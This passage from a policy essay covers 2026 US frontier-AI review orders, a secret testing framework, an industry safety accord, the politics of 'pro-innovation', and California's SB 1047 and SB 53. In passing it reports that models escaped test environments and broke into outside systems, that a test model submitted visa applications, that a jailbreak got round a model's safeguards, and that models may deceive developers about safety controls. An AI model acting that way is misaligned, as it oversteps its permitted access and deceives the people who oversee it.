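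Officials reportedly debated for months how to respond, with some worried about cyberattacks and others about holding the industry back, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says Trump withdrew an early version of the order for fear of hurting American competitiveness. He signed a very similar one on 2 June. The main difference was a review period of 30 days instead of 90, according to the commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. It calls the order a major win for the "safety contingent" inside the administration and a loss for the wing around Sacks, but also a mistake, because the order is a step towards licensing and keeps the details classified.

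Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review works in three steps:

1. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The tests and the threshold are classified.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
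3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

Critics soon argued that the government was licensing models anyway. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its top models offline. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. It objects that officials had no agreed threshold and hadn't run a formal test. Later that month OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme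 was really involuntary preapproval, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed. Altman's May 2023 proposal to the Senate had also been to license powerful models, but with a public agency in charge.

This reversal fits Leicht's point about scarcity quite well, even though a warning from AI experts moved a government that had views of its own and disliked the safety movement. General explanations of AI are no longer scarce, but inside information about the newest models is, and the labs hold it. Anthropic knew what an unreleased model could do, which independent experts did not. It also gave up sales by limiting the release, which made its warning more credible. Whittlestone's advice to prepare for incidents also looks good in hindsight, since both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that models had escaped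 their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

### A secret framework and an open letter

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that presidential advisers told the companies they wouldn't test open-weight models for now. This is an odd gap for a safety programme, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, but it spared the White House a fight with open-source developers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company can't really refuse to cooperate once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

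The government did not publish the framework. In September more than two dozen organisations sent a letter asking it to. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) was the first report of the letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, led the effort. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, signed alongside Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The signatories argued that secrecy would reduce public trust and could entrench the biggest labs, since smaller and open-source companies didn't know the rules. They also argued that Congress should be involved.

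The members of this coalition wanted to read a document, so they were neither blocking nor enacting a policy. They didn't have to agree on what the document should say, which is probably why such different groups could sign within weeks. If the government ever publishes the framework, Public Citizen might find it too weak and Americans for Prosperity too strict, and they may well end up on opposite sides.

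Neither the letter nor a lawsuit has worked so far. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of presidential power, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accuses the administration of setting up the process without any legal authority. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.

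Two weeks before that refusal, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters a great deal to the British institute, which depends on American labs to give it access voluntarily.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies publicly signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as signatories, though accounts differ on whether Meta signed. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire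 an outside auditor, and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the whole system. The accord created no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third topic is close to the loss of control that safety advocates have worried about since before 2023, and it goes beyond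 the June order, which measured only hacking ability.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a more immediate task falls to Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, who is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The members didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so it's unclear what would happen to a lab that didn't report an incident.

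### What is left of the 2023 alliance

Government testing is the part of this cooperation that has lasted. The British and American institutes both survived a change of government and were renamed. The British institute was still publishing warnings about deceptive behaviour and autonomous attacks by leading models in the summer of 2026, and the American one, now called CAISI, tests models from more labs than it did under Biden.

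Biden's reporting rule, the only binding requirement, was the first to end. He had created it by executive order, so the next president could end it the same way. Voluntary testing was easier to keep because it required little of a new government and gave it information it turned out to want.

In 2025 California made one of the Seoul commitments law by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The more demanding commitment, to hold back a model that a company can't make safe enough, still depends on the company's own judgement. The 2026 accord, as Mascellino describes it, requires audits but doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

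The extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration were mostly agreements on wording. OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei both signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023. By August 2026, OpenAI wanted a single federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models. Neither had broken a promise, because the statement didn't commit them to any policy.

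Independent safety experts have lost the most influence. In 2023 they briefed a prime minister. Three years later, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards had to ask in an open letter for seven pages that the labs had already discussed with the White House. Intelligence and defence officials now run much of the American testing effort. Their involvement makes it harder for Republicans to dismiss testing as a Democratic cause, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are good.

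## What does "pro-innovation" mean in AI politics?

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both call their policies "pro-innovation". They have used the phrase for a plan to regulate AI, a government testing institute and a campaign against state AI laws. The phrase is therefore a poor guide to what a group wants, but it is useful to people building a coalition because groups that would disagree about a bill can all say they favour innovation.

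### From a white paper to super PACs

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, defined "pro-innovation" as "enabling rather than stifling responsible innovation", a definition that leaves open what counts as responsible. The paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a way to challenge decisions, for existing regulators to apply without a new law. JD Supra's *The UK's approach to AI* describes the wish for a "pro-innovation" regime as a refrain in the government's technology policies, often tied to "Brexit freedoms".

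By the time the UK government responded to comments on the white paper, it had founded the AI Safety Institute. It now described the same approach as "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety".

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, was officially the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens with findings that AI could speed up medicine and climate science but could also help people create weapons of mass destruction. It also finds that startups and academics, as well as large companies, should have access to computing power, so it planned a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute. But CalCompute depended on money from a later budget, while the safety duties did not. Startup founders who read the bill could reasonably have thought its rules were definite but its benefit to them was uncertain.

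In March 2025, a month after Vance's speech in Paris, more than 20 technology founders and executives, calling themselves the AI Innovators Alliance (2025), wrote to Sacks and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the letter, and its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, signed it. The signatories wanted the American safety institute to lead work on standards for testing AI. They argued that without such standards, uncertainty would deter investors, and Europe or China would set the global rules. They also asked for more technical staff in government and for support for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot that gives researchers and entrepreneurs access to computing power and data.

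The phrase "pro-innovation" appears in MacKenzie's press release, *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, but not in the letter. The release quotes Gastfriend as placing the institute and NAIRR "squarely on the pro-innovation side". Gastfriend was trying to defend a Biden-era safety programme in terms the new administration already used.

That August the Tech Right launched the super PAC Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, told Fox News that it supported "pro-innovation candidates" who understood the need for a national framework. In practice, this mostly means candidates who oppose a patchwork of state laws, but they don't have to oppose all regulation. Three Democrats whom the group endorsed in May 2026 had all said that AI needs to be regulated,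 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two months later a spokesperson was still promising "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Others don't accept the label. After the midterms, Chow called such groups "pro-acceleration" in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). The rival Public First network wrote of the industry's "anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

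### How a vague idea holds a coalition together

The political scientists Béland and Cox call an idea a "coalition magnet" if it attracts groups with different interests and political organisers use it to bring them together. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. The idea has to be ambiguous enough for each group to find its own aim in it. *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change* (Mohun Himmelweit and Lee, 2022) describes how such a magnet forms. Organisers present an idea in a new way, and influential people adopt it and make it respectable. The idea then unites groups that had been at odds, or interests groups that had ignored the issue.

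Mohun Himmelweit and Lee tested the concept on childcare policy in four countries. In Germany and South Korea, politicians presented public childcare as an answer to several problems at once, and employers and conservatives came to support or at least accept it. Politicians in Japan tied it mainly to the low birth rate, while those in England gave scattered reasons. Reform went further and lasted longer in Germany and South Korea. The enrolment figures fit this account only partly. The share of under-threes in childcare rose from 17% to 38% in Germany between 2005 and 2018, but it also doubled in Japan, from 16% to 32%.

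AI groups interpret "innovation" to fit their own aims. The AI Alliance, which includes Meta and IBM, favours "open innovation", meaning that developers can share models without disproportionate regulation. In *AIN Praises White House Leadership on AI*, the American Innovators Network calls startups and open-source developers the backbone of the AI revolution and praises Trump for countering China. Gastfriend thinks innovation requires public standards and research.

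The idea has brought groups together most effectively in letters about the budget of NIST, the agency that houses the testing institute. In May 2025 Public Knowledge (2025), a digital-rights group, published a letter from organisations with "a wide range of AI policy goals", including Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Accountable Tech, who agreed that NIST needed full funding to advance "responsible innovation". In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Congress a similar letter with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation had also signed an earlier letter to the Senate alongside Amazon and a trade association for large technology companies.

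None of these signatories had to accept a new legal duty. SB 1047 would have created new duties, and the AI Alliance opposed it and asked for exceptions for open-source models. The bill's supporters could still use the word "innovation", but they couldn't write a clause that held developers responsible for a model and also let them publish it without that responsibility.

"Pro-innovation" is also a weaker magnet than childcare was. The German and Korean coalitions had many reasons to support one policy, whereas AI groups use the same word for conflicting policies. Both sides have even cited Trump's first-term AI policy. In March 2025 i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) cited his 2019 executive order to defend NIST. A year later Independent Women (2026) and its allies praised his first-term "pro-innovation AI framework" while urging Congress to remove barriers to American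 leadership in AI.

### Do safety rules raise trust and adoption?

Some people call safety rules pro-innovation because they think the rules make customers more willing to use AI. According to the white paper, people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it, which will reduce demand and hurt innovation. The paper reports that companies repeatedly told the government how much consumer trust mattered, and that product safety laws had encouraged companies to invent safer products. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argued to the second Trump administration that AI accidents could erode public trust and stall progress.

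*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some theoretical support. In its model, one company builds a general AI system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. When a regulator sets suitable safety standards for the company and the specialists, safety and performance can both be higher than without regulation, because the standards commit each side to doing its share. Weak standards for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe. This raises a concern about the British approach, which aimed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

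The claim is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show that any particular AI safety law increased adoption. The model describes how companies might behave under certain assumptions, and the white paper's product safety example is about the direction of innovation rather than the amount. A weak rule can also increase people's trust in a product without making it safer.

### Do light rules protect growth?

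The white paper also warned that "rigid and onerous" legislation could hold back AI. Small companies often can't afford to both follow complicated rules and build new products, and most British digital technology companies have fewer than 50 employees. Economists who studied Google's app store found evidence for this concern. After the EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018, they found, about a third of apps left the store and launches of new apps fell by about half.

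But companies also told the British government that the lack of a common approach to AI created uncertainty that could stifle innovation. Much of their complaint was about inconsistent rules, so it was as much an argument for clear rules as for light ones. The founders' letter made the same point about missing standards.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and denies that removing safeguards makes a country more competitive. If each country drops its safeguards for fear of the others, all of them face more danger. This is a good objection to deregulating for the sake of national security, but it doesn't measure what rules cost a company.

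The case for light rules is strongest when a law covers thousands of small companies, as the privacy law did. It is weaker for a law like SB 1047, which initially applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Even such a law might hurt a startup if it made a large lab less willing to share its model.

### Do public goods serve both sides?

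Public computing and technical standards seem to be the easiest policies to agree on. The founders' letter argued that the high fixed cost of training AI favours large incumbents, and that public computing would help startups and academics compete. The AI Alliance, which fought SB 1047, also asked the Trump administration to formalise NAIRR, so it wants the same programme as a group that campaigns for safeguards. The letter also attributes American leadership in chip design and communications networks partly to government support for national and global standards.

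Public goods need public money, however, and CalCompute had no guaranteed budget. The British white paper left access to computing power out of its regulatory plan, although the government had separately announced £900 million for it. More computing power doesn't necessarily improve safety, since researchers can use it to make models more capable as well as to test them.

Whether standards help depends on who writes them and whether anyone has to follow them. Standards that independent scientists develop can give regulators something to enforce, but those that companies write for themselves may mostly protect what the companies already do.

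### Innovation as a threat

*Innovation or irrelevance*, an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, describes how large technology companies used the word "innovation" to oppose three EU laws: the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The companies argued that innovation brings growth, while regulation would make Europe stagnate and lose influence. Before the first two laws had been published, a Google-funded think tank report predicted that they would eliminate two million jobs and reduce economic output by €85 billion. A former chief competition economist of the European Commission quickly disputed the figures.

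Companies also paid for groups that claimed to speak for small businesses. One, the Connected Commerce Council, sent members of the European Parliament voting advice that listed small businesses as signatories. When journalists contacted the businesses, most didn't remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the council, and Google funded the council's European work. The council told SOMO that it disclosed this partnership and helped small businesses take part in policymaking. If the journalists were right, the list gave politicians false evidence of broad support.

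The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from several of the companies, replied that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. That may be true, but SOMO responds that companies choose to fund organisations whose analysis will mostly support them, so honest researchers can still contribute to a one-sided debate.

According to SOMO, politicians dropped a full ban on advertising that tracks people online because they feared looking "anti-innovation". SOMO's account of how lobbying changed three EU laws relies heavily on interviews with campaigners. The EU still passed all three, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening and delaying parts of one of them, the AI Act, to make Europe more competitive.

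Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same message, that "regulation stifles innovation", in 100 articles about the negotiations over the AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples of corporate influence over regulation, and this message was among the dominant narratives. The study shows that the message was common in coverage of these events, but it did not measure how often it changed a politician's mind. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes a similar "narrative attack" in the United States.

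### Can safety language weaken oversight too?

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety research, as well as appeals to innovation, to steer governments away from binding rules. Its main example is the testing of AI models. Labs promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, which assumes that the tests are reliable. But the same companies say the science of testing is too immature for detailed laws. Anthropic, for instance, wrote during the debate over SB 1047 that this immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then becomes the policy priority, while the promises stay voluntary.

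Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final law included an exemption, though not for high-risk systems. This gives companies a reason to call a model "open source" even when they keep much of it closed.

A lab that calls detailed rules premature can repeat the argument indefinitely, because it can always say that the science needs another year. Anthropic may still have been right that such rules were premature, and Yew and Judge don't claim that testing is useless or that labs are insincere. An advocate who accepts the argument could ask the lab to name the result that would make the tests good enough for a law.

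### Renaming safety as security

Safety advocates have found "security" the most tempting new label, but Leicht warned that politicians would see through it. Leicht thinks a new name can work if it signals a change that has already happened, and asks which of their 2023 proposals advocates would give up. Adding secure data centres and tougher export controls to the old list had not removed its negative political associations. A new name might gain acceptance after some years, but Leicht doubts that advocates have that long.

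A reader of Leicht's essay suggests that "security" may be more than a new label for "safety". In the reader's view, "safety" is about the harm we might do to others, while "security" is about the harm others might do to us, and governments cooperate only over security. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten governments directly, so loss of control could belong on a security agenda.

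The American institute has signed more testing agreements since changing its name, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cites. This is only weak evidence that the new name helped, because those three date from May 2026, a month after Anthropic's warning about Mythos.

A new name can also narrow an institute's work, as it did in Britain. Germany is planning its own institute, and LawAI, a legal research group, describes the institute's scope as unsettled. The original government decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, but the plan is for the first team to cover both "security", under the federal cybersecurity office, and "safety", under the agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks. If the institute's scope is limited to cybersecurity, it may have little authority to study a model that deceives its users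 without hacking anything.

### Policies that serve both aims

The best reply to these objections is to choose the policy first and the label afterwards. Whittlestone favours proposals that also serve a government's other goals, but warns advocates against pretending that a safety measure is something else. Some policies do serve both safety and other goals. Using AI to develop vaccines would support a growing industry and protect people against pathogens designed with AI. Government monitoring of new models can reveal dangerous abilities and help officials spot useful technology early.

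An advocate can test such a proposal by asking whether each partner would still want it if the others' reasons were wrong. Vaccine research passes, since it would be valuable even if nobody used AI to design a pathogen. NIST's standards work probably passes too, because companies that doubt catastrophic risk still want reliable ways to measure what models can do.

A rule that makes a lab hold back a dangerous model is much harder to defend this way. It might protect the industry from a disaster that would turn the public against AI, but a lab that doesn't expect the disaster sees only a delayed product. Even if supporters call the rule pro-innovation, they have to argue that the delay is justified.

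## Why did open-source developers and startups fight California's safety bill?

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote the bill, aimed it at a handful of large labs, and no model in mid-2024 was big enough to fall under it. Startups and open-source developers were still among its loudest opponents. Some objected to early drafts that Wiener later changed. The lasting objection was about who would be responsible for a model after strangers modified it.

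### What the bill required

Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model" had to be trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in its June analysis of the bill that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing. From 2027, a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

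The bill covered a model only if its training passed both the computing and the cost thresholds, so falling computing prices would gradually have exempted models. If the price of computing halved, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer apply. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* called this nonsensical, because one company would have to follow the rules for a model that a competitor could build six months later without having to follow them. The committee saw the problem too, and noted that the legislature might one day have to lower the cost threshold.

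The duties were about preventing "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer's duties changed as the model progressed:

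1. **Before training**, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. The public would get a redacted copy.
2. **Before release**, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
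3. **After release**, it had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and send in a signed statement of compliance every year. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A court would judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care partly by comparing its safety plan with those of similar developers.

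The bill also required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, protected employees who reported dangers, and set out plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

### The shutdown switch and the modified copy

The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers first. According to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, an early draft required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. Developers can't do that once they have published a model's weights, because the copies are on other people's computers. The alliance concluded that the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level.

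Wiener and the committee eventually fixed this. For modified copies, the June amendments limited the shutdown duty to those the developer controls, and the committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" about built-in kill switches. The June wording didn't clearly apply the same limit to unmodified models, but the final text did.

Modified models were a harder problem. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on new data. Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could make such a broad guarantee. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's guidance suggested that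 a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as much text. Someone with a tiny budget could therefore change a model's behaviour while the original developer remained responsible for it.

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, explains how Wiener amended the bill to address this. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are the outside groups that promote a bill. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could change that figure. The original developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not be liable. The amendments also lowered the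 standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law.

These changes protected people who modify models much better than they protected companies that publish them. A company such as Meta still had to address in its safety plan what strangers might do with its weights. A lab with a closed model can monitor how customers use it, cut off abusers and fix safeguards that fail. A company that has published its weights can do none of this, so the same duty of care is harder for it to meet, and the safest way to comply may be not to publish.

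The AI Alliance had also asked for duties to apply only where the developer has control. Wiener agreed to this for shutdowns but never added the open-source exceptions the alliance wanted.

### Why startups fought a bill that exempted them

According to the AI Alliance, the early draft also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't name the benchmarks for comparing them. The draft might therefore have covered a startup with a small but efficient model. Wiener then added the $100 million test. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

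Many founders remained worried. Local News Matters (2024) describes a letter in which the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech".

The draft bill let developers escape most of its duties if they certified, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce rightly called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. The committee partly agreed and removed the exemption in June. That made the bill clearer but also stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to assess its risks.

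Another clause looked helpful to small customers but hurt startups. It required labs and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and barred them from unlawfully discriminating between buyers. Startups and larger companies complained about unintended consequences, and Wiener removed the clause in August.

The startups' best argument was that SB 1047 could cut off their main source of models even if it placed no requirements on them. Small companies often build on open models from much larger ones, and the AI Alliance warned that compliance costs could discourage the larger companies from publishing. By then, people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 modified versions to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Startups and open-source developers therefore shared an interest in keeping large companies' models open, and raising the bill's threshold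 for coverage couldn't satisfy it.

The complaints about direct costs were weaker, given the bill's $100 million threshold. In its letter, R Street warned about fees and paperwork, and predicted that the new regulator would examine companies' accounts to check that they were below the threshold. That might have annoyed a few firms with very large training budgets, and some founders may have been thinking of the larger companies they hoped to run later.

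### Who took which side

The committee's June 2024 list has 39 supporters and 19 opponents. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on economic power. Safety research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI supported the bill, as did the service workers' union SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation. Several small AI companies, including Elicit and Depict.ai, also supported it, so startups were not united against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it.

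The registered opponents were nearly all trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the National Federation of Independent Business. The Flasher Barricade Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance also signed, and look like the "tag-alongs" that Hula found in other lobbying coalitions. No open-source organisation was on the list. The committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce's argument that the shutdown duty would harm open source. The argument was reasonable whoever made it, but it was clearly useful to companies that had other reasons for opposing the bill.

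Among famous researchers, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun criticised it, according to Fortune (2024). Some of the opposition was also about who supported the bill. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of groups with ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, by writing "EA just doing EA things". When the bill passed the Assembly, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it.

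The labs differed more than the trade associations did:

- **Anthropic** had offered support if Wiener amended the bill. After he adopted many of its changes, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain. It liked the published safety plans and still worried that officials might intervene before any harm had occurred.
- **OpenAI** opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal regulation instead. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).
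- **Meta**, the leading American publisher of open weights, wrote that the bill would deter innovation in California. Google raised similar objections.
- **Elon Musk**, who owns the lab xAI, wrote on his social network X in August 2024 that California should probably pass it. He called this a tough call.

The August amendments persuaded Anthropic but few of the bill's other critics. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems".

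Opposition in the state Senate also grew, even though amendments had made the bill milder. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. According to Plural, a service that tracks state bills, the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16, and the Senate then approved it by 30 to 9.

Anthropic's explanation was that the bill's supporters had underestimated the damage from unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". This is plausible because opponents had already published their letters about kill switches and perjury by August, and a correction rarely reaches as many people as the original warning. Alternatively, senators may not have looked closely at the bill in the spring, before the lobbying began.

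### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic tasks if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before regulating, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

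Newsom's veto message does not mention open source or startups. He objected mainly to the bill's size and cost thresholds, even though Wiener had added the cost threshold as a concession, largely to reassure startups.

The veto message may not fully explain Newsom's decision. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models. If the size thresholds had been the decisive problem, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too.

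### What SB 53 dropped and what it kept

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on rules for the most advanced models. Li, who had criticised SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) describes SB 53 as a narrower bill about transparency.

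| Clause | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
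| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing cost, 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| New supervisory board | Yes | No |
| CalCompute | Plan only | Plan only |
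| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

*What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, promotes CalCompute and whistleblower protection as main features of SB 53, but SB 1047 already contained both. SB 53 added the revenue test, a transparency report for each model, and regular reports to the state summarizing the risks from models a company uses internally. Developers must also disclose when a model deceives them about its safety controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The fines are much smaller than in SB 1047, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own safety plan even if nobody gets hurt.

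For open-source developers, the most important change was that SB 53 dropped the liability clause that had made publishing a model's weights more expensive than keeping them secret. Wiener's office stressed that the bill creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. A company can publish the weights of a very large model as long as it also publishes its plan and its test results.

The final law doesn't require outside audits, though it nearly did. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted them to start in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow.

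Opposition shrank a great deal. The Senate analysis lists 48 supporters and 8 opponents, and the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7.

| Group | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour, without a clear endorsement | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI and Meta | Opposed | Not on the list of opponents; welcomed the law after Newsom signed it |
| California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet | Opposed | Opposed |
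| Business Software Alliance | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
| National Federation of Independent Business | Opposed | On neither list |
| Oakland Privacy | Supported if amended | Supported |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Supported if amended | On neither list |
| SEIU California, Elicit and Depict.ai | Supported | Supported |
| California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media | Not on the June 2024 list | Supported |

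The Chamber of Progress is not on the list of opponents, but it sent a letter opposing SB 53. It argued that the safety plans would heavily burden startups and that a $100 million cost threshold was arbitrary. Both complaints were largely out of date by September, because the final version has no such threshold and applies its main duties to companies with $500 million in revenue.

### New York and Illinois

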